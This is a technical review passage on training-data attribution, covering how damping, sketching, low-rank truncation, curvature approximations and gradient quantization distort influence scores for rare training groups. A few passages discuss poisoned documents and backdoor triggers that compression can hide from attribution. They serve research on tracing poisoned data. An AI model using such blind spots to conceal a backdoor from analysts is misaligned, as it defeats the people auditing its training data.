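If the sketch is ten times as long as the effective dimension, μ is about 11% larger than λ. In the running example, where λ = 0.1, μ is 0.111. The common group's self-influence changes by 0.2%, and the rare group's falls by 9%, from 909 to 826. With a sketch twice as long as the effective dimension, μ would be 0.2 and the rare group's score would fall to 476, while the common group would still score 4.8. Random error adds to this shift, but the shift itself always lowers scores proportionally more in low-curvature directions.

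The formula also covers the case without explicit damping. If m is smaller than the rank, μ takes the value at which the effective dimension equals m. A random projection seldom erases any one training gradient, so the zero in the proof of the rank theorem is an extreme case. Usually, each direction keeps a share σ/(σ + μ) of its score, and the shares add up to m. If all nonzero eigenvalues are equal, a sketch half as long as the rank halves every score. If they differ, directions with large eigenvalues keep nearly all of their score, and most of the loss falls on those with small eigenvalues.

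LeJeune and colleagues prove that μ exceeds λ by at most the sum of F's eigenvalues divided by m. When F is the average outer product of the training gradients, that sum is the gradients' mean squared length. If it is 25, a sketch of 256 numbers can add damping of up to 0.098, which could reduce a rare member's self-influence from 10,000 to about 930 even when λ is zero. With 4,096 numbers, the extra damping is at most 0.006 and the self-influence stays above 6,200.

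LeJeune and colleagues prove their main result for projections with independent entries and extend it to a broader family. They find experimentally that common fast projections, such as Hadamard methods and sparse projections that map each parameter to one output, follow the extended theory.

### False scores for unfamiliar queries

Both of Hu and colleagues' theorems assume that the two gradients lie in the span of F. Training gradients do if the analyst computed F from all of them. A query on new text can have a component outside the span, pointing in a direction that no combination of training gradients can reproduce. (A training example that was not in the sample used to estimate F can have one too.)

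This component adds nothing to the true influence score, with or without damping, because a training gradient multiplied by the inverse of F + λI stays inside the span, at right angles to the component. Projection does not preserve the right angle, so the component then adds a false contribution to the score, which Hu and colleagues call leakage.

They prove that leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but their guarantee requires m to grow with the rank again, even when λ is positive. With damping, the bound is

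ε × |g| × |outside component of g′| × (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

where ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. For the rare group, with ‖F‖ = 5, λ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and an outside component of length 10, this allows a false score of about 10,000, next to a damped self-influence of 909.

A direct calculation for a Gaussian projection gives a much smaller typical value. If m is 4,096 and well above the effective dimension, the false score is about

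|g| × |outside component of g′| / ((σ + λ) × √m).

This comes to 14 for a rare member and 0.15 for a common one. Leakage is therefore larger for training examples in low-curvature directions, because the inverse enlarges their noise along with their signal. An analyst looking for the causes of an unusual query could find rare but unrelated examples near the top of the list.

### How faithful scores compare with retraining

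Hu and colleagues tested their theory on three small pairs of dataset and model. Two pairs used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one with logistic regression and the other with a simple neural network. The third used ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on the two-class image dataset CIFAR-2. Each pair had 5,000 training and 500 test examples, so the rank of F was at most 5,000. They repeated every measurement with five sparse projections.

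The eigenvalues declined quickly, so the effective dimension was far below the rank at moderate damping. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once the sketch size roughly equaled the effective dimension, which suggests that the constants in the theorem are modest and that leakage shrinks quickly as the sketch grows. Hu and colleagues expressed each error relative to the undamped self-influences, as in the theorem. In the running example, an error of 0.01 on that scale would be 1% of the common group's damped score and 11% of the rare group's.

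They then used LDS to compare the scores with the results of retraining. Stronger damping reduced approximation error because it left less room for sketching errors. But LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ, so the setting that best reproduced the damped score often didn't best predict retrained models. At the λ with the highest LDS, sketches 10 to 100 times as long as the effective dimension came close to the best attainable result.

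In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments, varying the settings of several attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-2 and GPT-2. LDS usually rose with λ and then fell. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled LDS. They also prove that LDS rises at first, under assumptions they acknowledge don't always hold.

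The results from Wang, Deng and colleagues also help explain why TRAK, which adds no damping by default, sometimes had a worse LDS with a longer sketch, even though a longer sketch should preserve more information. They found that sketches of 8,192 numbers did badly with little damping but beat shorter ones once λ was tuned. They attribute this to longer sketches bringing some eigenvalues of the projected curvature matrix closer to zero. This is consistent with the result from LeJeune and colleagues that sketching itself has a damping effect, which is stronger for shorter sketches.

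### Evidence that weak directions matter

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that low-curvature directions matter, even though strong damping is easy to approximate and some damping often improves LDS. Their method, ASTRA, keeps F at full size and solves for the damped inverse multiplied by a query's gradient. It starts from an easily computed approximation of F and refines the answer, typically over a few hundred steps per query.

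The extra accuracy improved LDS in almost all of the settings tested, from small regression tasks to GPT-2. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging ASTRA's attribution scores over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the approximation that takes less compute.

To see which directions produced the gain, they set λ to 0.0001 and restricted the scores to directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff. They tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.00001 on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Keeping only high-curvature directions lowered LDS substantially. LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the high-curvature directions and was still converging in the low-curvature ones.

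Iterative solvers converge last along directions with small eigenvalues. The standard solver repeatedly corrects its answer in small steps of size α, and the correction along each direction is proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has approximately the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to λ.

In the running example, taking 100 steps with α = 0.1 and no explicit damping amounts to damping of 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1. The common group's score is then essentially exact, but the rare group's score is only about 10% of its undamped value and would need around 2,300 steps in total to reach 90%. An analyst who reports λ = 0 may therefore still have damped the scores heavily by using a short sketch or stopping the solver early.

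### Errors in the curvature matrix

How the analyst approximates F also affects its accuracy along weak directions. A popular method, K-FAC, computes one matrix from the activations that enter a layer and another from the gradients at its output, then multiplies them together. This approximation is exact only if the activations and output gradients are independent.

A rare group can violate that assumption badly. Suppose each example is a single token, and the rare group's activations have length 2 and its output gradients length 5, both in directions that no other example uses. The group's gradient then has length 10, as before. With p = 0.0001, the activation matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.0004 along the group's direction, and the output matrix has one of 0.0025. K-FAC multiplies these eigenvalues, which counts the group's rarity twice and gives 0.000001 instead of the correct 0.01.

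Without damping, the group's self-influence would be 100 million instead of 10,000. With λ = 0.1, it would be 1,000 instead of 909, so damping masks most of the error. A refined version called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the mean squared gradient along each, which restores the correct eigenvalue in this example.

(Projection that follows the same two-sided structure has a stricter rank requirement. According to Hu and colleagues, an undamped sketch must be at least as long as the rank on each side separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs whose activations vary in every direction, this rules out any compression on the input side.)

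In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect attribution. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and compared the exact second derivatives of the loss with four increasingly rough approximations, ending with EK-FAC and K-FAC. Each setting required about 5,000 retrained models. More accurate curvature generally came with higher LDS, and the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC contributed the largest share of the approximation error in most settings.

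The size of an error was still a poor predictor of its effect on LDS. After only 10 passes through the data, replacing the exact second derivatives with the simplest approximation accounted for 3.5% of the total error but about 72% of the total loss in LDS. Hong and colleagues used no damping. They discarded directions with eigenvalues below 0.0001 in absolute value and did not test other cutoffs, so their results don't show how much the weakest directions contribute.

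### Fidelity to the score and fidelity to retraining

Hu and colleagues conclude that an analyst can safely lose low-curvature directions, while Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that good influence estimates need them. Both can be right because they use different standards of comparison. Hu and colleagues' theorem is about how far the compressed score is from the damped score, whereas the ASTRA experiments test how well a score predicts the results of actual retraining. Hu and colleagues note this tension and leave it as an open problem.

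In the running example, damping with λ = 0.1 reduces the rare group's self-influence from 10,000 to 909, and a sketch ten times as long as the effective dimension reduces it further to 826. The theorem applies only to the 83 lost to sketching, not the 9,091 lost to damping, because its reference is the unsketched damped score. A very large λ would bring the sketched and unsketched scores closer together, but both would then be little more than plain inner products.

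The undamped score is also an imperfect reference. It estimates the effect of removing one example, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons for doubting that target. The usual changes that make F invertible move the score away from the actual effect of removal. That effect also depends heavily on chance differences between training runs, and it can miss what a group of examples does together. For example, removing one of 100 examples that teach the same behaviour leaves 99 that still teach it.

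Retraining tests are a more direct check, but the ones in these studies reveal little about rare groups because all four rely on LDS for ordinary test examples. A λ that maximises LDS therefore balances noise against influences common enough to affect those tests, and a small group may need less damping. In the running example, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the rare group's self-influence from 909 to 5,000, still twice that of the noise unique to one example. The common group's score would rise only from 4.90 to 4.99, which would be unlikely to change LDS noticeably.

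## Low-rank approximation and the directions it drops

Low-rank approximation keeps the strongest directions and discards the rest, whereas damping weakens low-curvature directions gradually. A rare group's direction is therefore kept only if it ranks high enough.

### How truncation ranks directions

Suppose an analyst stacks the gradients of all n training examples into a matrix, one row per example. The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses this matrix as a sum of terms. Each term has a direction in parameter space, a list of how much of that direction each example's gradient contains, and a singular value that measures the term's overall strength. Truncated SVD keeps the k terms with the largest singular values. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no matrix of rank k comes closer to the original in total squared error. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation,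 although analysts usually subtract the average row first.

The square of a singular value is the sum over all examples of the squared gradient along its direction, and dividing it by n gives the eigenvalue of F. For a group with its own direction, this eigenvalue is again p·a². In the running example, the squared singular value is 200,000 × 25 = 5,000,000 for the common group and 100 × 100 = 10,000 for the rare group.

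People usually choose k to keep a set share of the variance, such as 99%. The rare group holds only 0.2%, so this rule drops it. A thousand rare groups, each with its own direction, would together hold two-thirds of the variance, but truncating to 100 directions would still lose at least 900 of them.

A truncated SVD of the same gradients drops the same directions every time, while each new random projection matrix gives the analyst another chance to see a weak direction.

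### The best directions on average

In September 2026, Heo and colleagues proposed EOGP, a method for choosing which directions to keep when truncation is unavoidable and future queries are unknown. EOGP starts from half-whitened gradients, in which each component is divided by the square root of its damped eigenvalue, σ + λ. The damped influence score is then the inner product of the half-whitened query and training gradients.

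Storing only k coordinates removes part of each training gradient. Among queries of length 1 after half-whitening, the one with the largest error points along the missing part, so the largest squared error for that example is the missing part's squared length. Heo and colleagues average this error over all training examples. PCA of the half-whitened gradients minimises the average, and the minimum is the sum of the eigenvalues PCA drops.

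Half-whitening narrows the gap between the two groups. If the same matrix F describes both the curvature and the training gradients, each eigenvalue σ becomes σ/(σ + λ). With λ = 0.1, the new eigenvalue is 0.98 for the common group and 0.09 for the rare one, a ratio of 11 instead of 500. But the order stays the same, because σ/(σ + λ) increases with σ.

The proof takes the worst case over queries but only the average over training examples, so losing a rare group adds little to the average error. Dropping the rare direction causes a worst-case squared error of 909 for each of the group's 100 members, which is their entire damped self-influence, but this averages only 0.09 over a million examples. Dropping the common direction causes an error of only 4.9 per member, but it affects 200,000 examples, so the average is 0.98. If PCA can keep only one direction, it therefore keeps the common one.

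A criterion based on the worst-affected training example would keep the rare direction, since an error of 4.9 is much smaller than one of 909. But it would be hard to use in practice, because the noise unique to each ordinary example has a damped self-influence of 250, and no short representation can keep a million separate noise directions.

PCA on the full gradients of a large model takes too much compute, so EOGP approximates it in two stages. The first stage keeps 262,144 directions per linear layer, chosen by their eigenvalues in an estimate of the curvature. In the 32-billion-parameter model, that is about 0.4% of the directions in an average layer. The second stage applies PCA to the gradients within this smaller space. It uses the real training labels, whereas the curvature estimate uses labels drawn from the model's predictions. A group can therefore move up the ranking in the second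 stage if the trained model still assigns low probability to its labels. But the second stage can't recover a direction that the first dropped.

On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than any other compressed method tested with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to the LDS of uncompressed K-FAC scores, which use 162 MB gradients. Heo and colleagues also removed the 50 to 300 text blocks that each method ranked as most influential and retrained the model. Perplexity increased more with EOGP's rankings than with those of the other compressed methods. EOGP stores one bit per coordinate, so it fits more coordinates into the same space, but it was also ahead on a 7-billion-parameter model when every method stored the same number of coordinates at the same precision.

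Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues compared the rankings with those from uncompressed EK-FAC scores. With less than 16 KB per example, EOGP was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage. Giving two of those methods the same half-whitening did not close the gap. Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable stand-in for retraining results on ordinary queries. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with LDS.

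These results provide little evidence about rare groups. The OLMo 2 tests ranked 1,000 candidate training examples for 100 queries. A random set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no member of a group that makes up 0.01% of the data, so a method could lose the whole group without affecting its measured accuracy.

### Zero weight or extra weight

EOGP gives every dropped direction a weight of zero. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2022) had earlier done the same using far fewer directions. It used Arnoldi iteration, which finds the strongest directions of a matrix without writing out the matrix. The iteration starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the curvature matrix, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

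Each multiplication scales the component along a direction by that direction's eigenvalue. After two multiplications, a component along the common direction has grown 250,000 times as much as one along the rare direction, so the early vectors mostly capture strong directions. Schioppa and colleagues used 200 multiplications and typically kept between 10 and 100 directions, which made influence scores practical to compute for models with up to 300 million parameters.

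One of two arguments for keeping only strong directions is a bound showing that dropping small eigenvalues barely changes a quadratic approximation of the training loss. This is weak support for dropping them when computing influence scores. Computing a score involves dividing by the eigenvalues, so a direction that matters little for the loss can matter a lot for the score.

They also argue that if the curvature estimate is equally noisy in every direction, the variance of the result along each direction is proportional to 1/σ². The variance would then be 250,000 times as large along the rare direction as along the common one. This is a good reason not to trust undamped scores in weak directions, but damping already removes much of the problem. With λ = 0.1, the ratio falls to about 2,150.

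Schioppa and colleagues also tried to approximate the inverse directly by keeping the directions in which it is largest, which are those in which the original matrix is smallest, but this worked less well.

In one of their main tests, they scrambled the translations in 256 of 4,096 sentence pairs and ranked all the pairs by self-influence, using a translation model trained on clean data. With 20 directions, Arnoldi reached an average precision of 54%, compared with 28% for a random projection to 20 numbers. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, random projection did slightly better. Scrambled translations conflict with the patterns in most of the data, so their gradients probably have large components along strong directions. A group of examples whose gradients lie mainly along a direction specific to that group would be harder to find.

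LoRIF, the method from Li and colleagues, drops weak directions from the curvature matrix F but not from the gradients. It first gives every direction a weight of 1/λ, as if F were zero, then corrects the weights of the r strongest directions to 1/(σ + λ). The remaining directions keep the larger weight of 1/λ.

The table shows self-influence in the running example with λ = 0.1 when both methods keep only the common direction.

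| | Common group | Rare group | Noise unique to one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 5 | 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| Exact damped score | 4.9 | 909 | 250 |
| Dropped directions get zero | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped directions get 1/λ | 4.9 | 1,000 | 250 |

Setting the weight to zero removes the rare group along with the noise. Using 1/λ keeps both and overestimates the rare group's score by only 10%. The overestimate is a factor of 1 + σ/λ, so it is small if every dropped eigenvalue is well below λ. But with λ = 0.001, the rare group would score 100,000 instead of 9,091.

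Li and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue among the kept directions. If the eigenvalues decline slowly, the largest dropped eigenvalues can exceed λ, and the scores for those directions are then more than twice what they should be. Li and colleagues' public code has an option that approximates the dropped part of F by giving all of its directions the same curvature.

Li and colleagues argue that truncation does so little harm because weak directions are "suppressed twice". Their correction is small, and training gradients contain little of them on average. Neither point means that a rare group's score disappears. A small correction leaves the weight close to 1/λ, and the average gradient can be small even though the group's 100 members have large gradients.

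### Keeping one pattern per document

LoRIF saves most of its storage by compressing each gradient separately. In each linear layer, it projects both sides of a document's gradient matrix, as LoGra does. The projected matrix is a sum of outer products, one per token, and LoRIF replaces it with the closest single outer product. This reduces a 64-by-64 matrix from 4,096 numbers to 128.

Earlier attribution work had also used low-rank gradients. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues stored query gradients at rank 32, as Li and colleagues note. Grosse's team recomputed the training gradients for each batch of queries, and smaller query gradients let them handle more queries in one pass.

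On GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B, a single outer product kept only 30% to 39% of the projected gradient's squared length, depending on the type of layer. On Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, it kept 55% to 74%.

The missing part may include what an analyst is looking for. Suppose a poisoned document consists mostly of ordinary text. In one layer, the ordinary text contributes an outer product of length 8 to the gradient, and the trigger contributes one of length 6. The two involve separate inputs and outputs of the layer. The single outer product closest to the gradient is then the one from the ordinary text, so the approximation drops all of the trigger's contribution. The document's score for a query about the backdoor would be zero in that layer.

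Rank-1 storage drops a pattern when it is weaker than another pattern in the same document, so even a pattern that appears in many documents can be lost. Adding up the scores of all 100 poisoned documents would not recover it. The pattern may still be kept in other layers where it is the stronger of the two, or if the analyst stores more than one outer product.

We can separate the two kinds of loss using Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2. The storage figures below cover all 232,585 training examples.

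| Sketch and curvature directions kept per layer | LDS with full sketches | LDS with low-rank sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sketch, 2,048 directions | 0.208 (144 GiB) | 0.139 at rank 1 (4 GiB) |
| Larger sketch, 4,096 directions | 0.353 (2,298 GiB) | 0.207 at rank 1 (17 GiB) |
| Larger sketch, 16,384 directions | 0.388 (2,298 GiB) | 0.343 at rank 32 (511 GiB) |

Rank-1 storage lowered LDS by a third or more, while truncating the curvature lowered it much less. With the smaller sketch and rank-1 storage, using every curvature direction raised LDS only from 0.139 to 0.141. With the larger sketch, quadrupling the number of directions raised it from 0.353 to 0.388.

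The trade is still worthwhile for typical queries, because the saved space allows a much larger sketch. LoGra reached an LDS of 0.137 with 36 GiB of storage, nearly nine times what LoRIF used to reach 0.139. On OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues took one training step on the eight highest-ranked examples for each query and measured how much more likely the queried response became. LoRIF scored 0.99 and LoGra 0.55, with LoRIF using less than half the storage. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model used as a judge, rated LoGra's top result completely irrelevant for 32% of queries and LoRIF's for 18%.

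Two further experiments come closer to measuring the influence of small groups. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences, then removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time, and repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra. Because the training set was so small, though, even a single sequence made up about 0.1% of it.

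They removed the examples that each method ranked highest for a query from the full training set, then retrained the model. The largest removal, the top quarter, raised perplexity on the query by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGra's, a small but clear difference. The smallest removal, the top 128 examples, raised it by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGra's, too close to tell apart with only ten queries.

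### Finding the directions from a sample

Analysts usually fit the directions on a sample, and a rare group may not be in it. Of samples of 10,000, 37% miss the rare group entirely and another 37% contain exactly one member. In those samples with one member, PCA can't separate what the group has in common from what is peculiar to that member. Schioppa and colleagues used batches of 512 examples for each multiplication in the Arnoldi iteration, and 95% of such batches would contain no member of the group.

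Even if the sample does contain the group, noise can hide its direction. Statisticians study this with a simple model in which data have the same noise variance σ² in each of d directions, plus extra variance θ along one of them. (Here σ² is a noise level, not an eigenvalue of F.) For a sample of n, PCA can detect the extra direction only if

θ > σ²√(d/n).

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, which holds in the limit where d and n grow together. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered it for complex-valued data, and Baik and Silverstein gave the version above.

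EOGP fits its PCA on 10,000 conversations in a space of 262,144 dimensions, so √(d/n) is 5.12 and a direction needs extra variance of more than five times the noise level. A group adds variance of p·a², and an ordinary gradient in this model is about √d × σ = 512σ long. The table shows how strong a group's shared pattern would have to be.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Share p | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
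| Smallest detectable length a | 5σ | 226σ |
| Relative to an ordinary gradient | 1% | 44% |

With a sample of one million instead of 10,000, the rare group's pattern would be detectable at only 14% of the length of an ordinary gradient. The smallest detectable variance falls with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times more data makes it 10 times smaller.

These figures are only a rough guide. The model assumes Gaussian data, and a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 examples is far from Gaussian. The model also assumes equal noise in every direction, which real gradients don't have, although half-whitening makes their noise somewhat more even. Finally, *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that with a finite sample, the probability of losing the direction increases gradually as the noise grows, with no sharp cut-off.

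PCA can estimate a direction poorly even when the extra variance is above the threshold. A formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. In the EOGP example, the squared cosine is only 0.21 at twice the threshold, so projecting onto the estimated direction would keep about a fifth of the pattern's squared length. Keeping half would require extra variance of 5.5 times the threshold. Below the threshold, the squared cosine tends to zero.

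The sample eigenvalues are misleading too. In the same example, noise alone produces sample eigenvalues of up to about 37σ², and a direction at twice the threshold, with a true variance of 11σ², would have a sample eigenvalue of 40σ². On a plot of the eigenvalues, that direction would look barely stronger than noise, and a reader might think both were much larger than they are.

*Sparse PCA* (2024) reviews a proof that no method can reliably detect the direction below the threshold if all directions are equally likely. To do better, an analyst would need prior knowledge about the direction, such as that it involves only a few coordinates.

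### What the weak directions contain

How much truncation hurts an analysis depends on whether the weak directions hold anything useful. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that restricting influence scores to high-curvature directions lowered LDS. Their experiments don't show what kind of information was lost, but the editing experiments by Merullo and colleagues do.

To find the low-curvature parts of a weight matrix, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and built a K-FAC approximation of the curvature. They then ranked the matrix's components by estimated curvature, kept the top ones that together held 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The edit nearly stopped the model from reciting passages from its training data. It also worked on famous historical quotations, which they had not used to design it, reducing the share that the model completed word for word from 99.9%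 to 16.1%.

For comparison, a method trained specifically to remove memorised passages reduced recitation of similar passages to 6%, but the model still completed 60% of the quotations. Low-curvature components therefore seem to support recitation in general, including of text the researchers never targeted. Deleting them also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

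They also tested the idea on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The model has to memorise each of these labels separately because nothing in the image predicts it. Deleting low-curvature components from two layers reduced the share of these images given their false label from 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Truncation improved the model here, but it would also have removed the evidence needed to trace the false labels.

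K-FAC probably makes the link between rarity and low curvature look stronger than it is, because it can count a group's rarity twice. Merullo and colleagues warn that weak directions may hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms, not just memorised details. On one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then incorrectly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

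Theoretical support comes from Kunstner and colleagues, who derived how the curvature for each class develops in a simple linear classifier. Once the model assigns examples to their correct classes with probability s, the curvature for a class is approximately

s(1 − s) × share of the class × mean squared input.

The share appears as a factor, as in the p·a² rule, but curvature also depends on the model's confidence. The first factor is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and about 0.01 at s = 0.99. A rare class that the model has learned very well can therefore have much lower curvature than its frequency alone would suggest. The same could be true of a well-learned backdoor, since the model produces the planted behaviour with near certainty after the trigger.

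The derivation assumes a very large number of classes and applies only to those more frequent than average, so it doesn't strictly cover the rarest ones. However, Kunstner and colleagues also saw curvature become correlated with class frequency in the last layer of deep networks.

### When removing weak components helps

An apparent counterexample comes from *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which replaced individual weight matrices in language models with low-rank approximations, a method called LASER. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the best single replacement raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data.

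Deleting the weak components did not make the answers worse, which is evidence that rare facts were not stored there. To see what the weak components did contain, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those components in the edited matrix. It answered with common words such as "the" or with wrong answers of the right type, for example the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. The researchers suggest that the strong components already held the right answer and that the weak ones kept the model from giving it.

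The size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. On the same questions, the best replacement raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J did not improve on a set of harder questions. But GPT-J's accuracy at predicting a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%. Truncation helped mainly in the later layers and lowered performance in the early ones. GPT-J's perplexity on its training data rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0 in the worse case.

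LASER and the curvature edit use different definitions of weak. LASER ranks components by the size of the weights and needs no data. A component can be large but rarely used, or small but involved in almost every input, so a component that ranks low by one method may not rank low by the other. Merullo and colleagues compared the two by also truncating weights by size. This reduced recitation of training passages to 3.0%, about as much as their own edit did. But they report the large losses on rare facts only for the curvature edit, so we can't tell whether truncation by size would have helped or harmed those facts in their model.

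Sharma and colleagues searched for the layer and degree of truncation that most improved accuracy on each task, while Merullo and colleagues searched for settings that suppressed memorised text without damaging the model too much. Each search favoured the kind of result it found, so neither shows how a truncation chosen only to save space would affect a particular rare fact.

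## Quantization of stored gradients and of the model under study

Quantization rounds each number to one of a few values so that it takes fewer bits to store, whereas projection and truncation reduce how many numbers are stored. Analysts quantize the gradients they store, and developers quantize a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. How much rounding damages a value depends on its size relative to the other values quantized in the same block, so rarity matters only when it affects those sizes.

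### Uniform rounding and one-bit storage

The simplest scheme is uniform rounding. It takes the largest absolute value S in a block of numbers and places equally spaced levels between −S and S. With b bits, the distance between levels is

step = S / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),

and each number moves to the nearest level. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so weights between −1 and 1 have a step of 0.14. At 8 bits it is 127 and the step is 0.008.

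Suppose further training changes every weight by 0.01. At 4 bits, a rounded weight changes only if the original crosses the midpoint between two levels. For a weight at a random position, the probability is 0.01/0.14, or about 7%, so the other 93% of the rounded weights stay the same. At 8 bits, the change is larger than the step, so every rounded weight changes.

Because the largest value sets the step, a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. One-bit storage avoids this by keeping only the sign of each number and one shared scale, the average absolute value. Small numbers can't round to zero, but large ones are stored at the same size as the rest. The table shows what happens to a vector with 1,000 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 20.

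| Storage | Small coordinates | Large coordinate | Large coordinate's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20 | 29% |
| 8 bits | 0.94 | 20 | 31% |
| 4 bits | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| One bit | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.1% |

A query that matches only the small coordinates scores zero with 4-bit storage, and a query that matches only the large coordinate gets 5% of its true score with one-bit storage. The total squared error is lower with one-bit storage, at 26% of the vector's squared length compared with 71% for 4-bit storage.

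### Rounding after a random projection

A Gaussian sketch spreads each direction across all of its coordinates, and the coordinates are approximately normally distributed, so rounding affects rare and common groups alike.

If the analyst stores only the signs of the training sketches and keeps the query at full precision, a weak match shrinks to √(2/π), or about 80%, of its former size relative to the noise. Restoring the original ratio takes π/2, or about 1.6, times as many coordinates, but each takes up one bit instead of the 16 used at half precision. In the earlier search for a cosine of 0.05 among a million examples, the sketch needed about 9,400 coordinates, which take up 19 KB at half precision. About 14,800 signs would detect the match equally well and take up 1.8 KB.

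In *QLESS*, Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) used rounded gradient sketches to choose fine-tuning data. They projected the gradients of about 270,000 training examples to 8,192 coordinates each and rounded each coordinate to between 1 and 8 bits. They then selected the 5% of examples whose gradients best matched those of sample questions from three benchmarks, fine-tuned a model on those examples and measured its average benchmark score. One-bit storage reduced the gradient collection from 16.5 GB to 1.0 GB.

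| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 70.35 | 64.71 |
| Selected with 16-bit gradients | 71.30 | 66.22 |
| 8-bit | 70.97 | 66.20 |
| 4-bit | 70.87 | 66.31 |
| 2-bit | 71.15 | 65.81 |
| One-bit | 70.72 | 65.93 |

Selection with one-bit gradients did almost as well as selection with 16-bit ones, but so did random selection, so the comparison is a weak test of whether rounding preserves the ranking. On Llama 3.1, the spread between repeated runs was larger than the benefit of 16-bit selection. The Llama 2 7B results are better evidence. Random selection scored 43.9, 16-bit gradients scored 47.8, and one-bit gradients scored 48.5.

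At 2 bits, uniform rounding can turn most values into zero because its only levels are −S, 0 and S. If 8,192 coordinates follow a normal distribution, the largest is about four standard deviations from zero, so around 95% of the values round to zero. At 4 bits, about 22% would. Ananta and colleagues report that most values became zero at both settings, so their gradients probably contained larger outliers than a normal distribution would produce. Basing the scale on the average absolute value instead of the largest raised the 2-bit score on Llama 2 from 47.3 to 48.1.

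The experiments did not test rare groups, and their benchmark scores would be unlikely to reveal the loss of one. With one-bit gradients, selecting 0.5% of the data (1,350 examples) worked about as well as selecting 5% (13,500 examples), so the score can't show whether the method correctly ranked a particular group of 27 examples, or 0.01% of the data.

### Rounding whitened gradients

EOGP, the method from Heo and colleagues, half-whitens and truncates gradients before storing their signs. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the one-bit version agreed with uncompressed rankings about as well as the 16-bit version when both stored the same number of coordinates, and better when both used the same amount of storage.

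One-bit storage worked less well for other methods. Heo and colleagues computed influence scores on GPT-2 from 16-bit and one-bit versions of the same coordinates. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores for the median query, by the size of the one-bit version.

| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
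| LoGra with PCA directions | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| LoGra with random directions | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

The one-bit scores for LoGra and GraSS got worse with more storage, and their LDS also fell. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening helps EOGP because it makes the coordinates more similar in size, and one-bit rounding gives them all the same size. Half-whitening can't be the only way to tolerate rounding, since LoRIF stores unwhitened gradients and its correlation stayed at 0.82.

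The order of rounding and curvature weighting probably matters as well. LoGra and GraSS apply the inverse curvature to gradients that are already rounded, which magnifies rounding errors in low-curvature directions. In the running example with λ = 0.1, an error along the rare direction counts 46 times as much as an equal error along the common one. Longer sketches contain more low-curvature directions, which could explain why they did worse. EOGP does half of the weighting before it rounds, which reduces the factor to about 7.

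Heo and colleagues didn't test rare groups either, and half-whitening may not protect them. It evens out the coordinates only on average over all examples, so a member of a rare group can still have one coordinate much larger than the rest. In the running example, half-whitening turns a rare member's component of 10 along the group's direction into 10/√0.11, or about 30. If EOGP keeps this direction as one of 2,048 coordinates and the others all have size 1, it accounts for 31% of the member's squared length before rounding and 0.05% afterwards.

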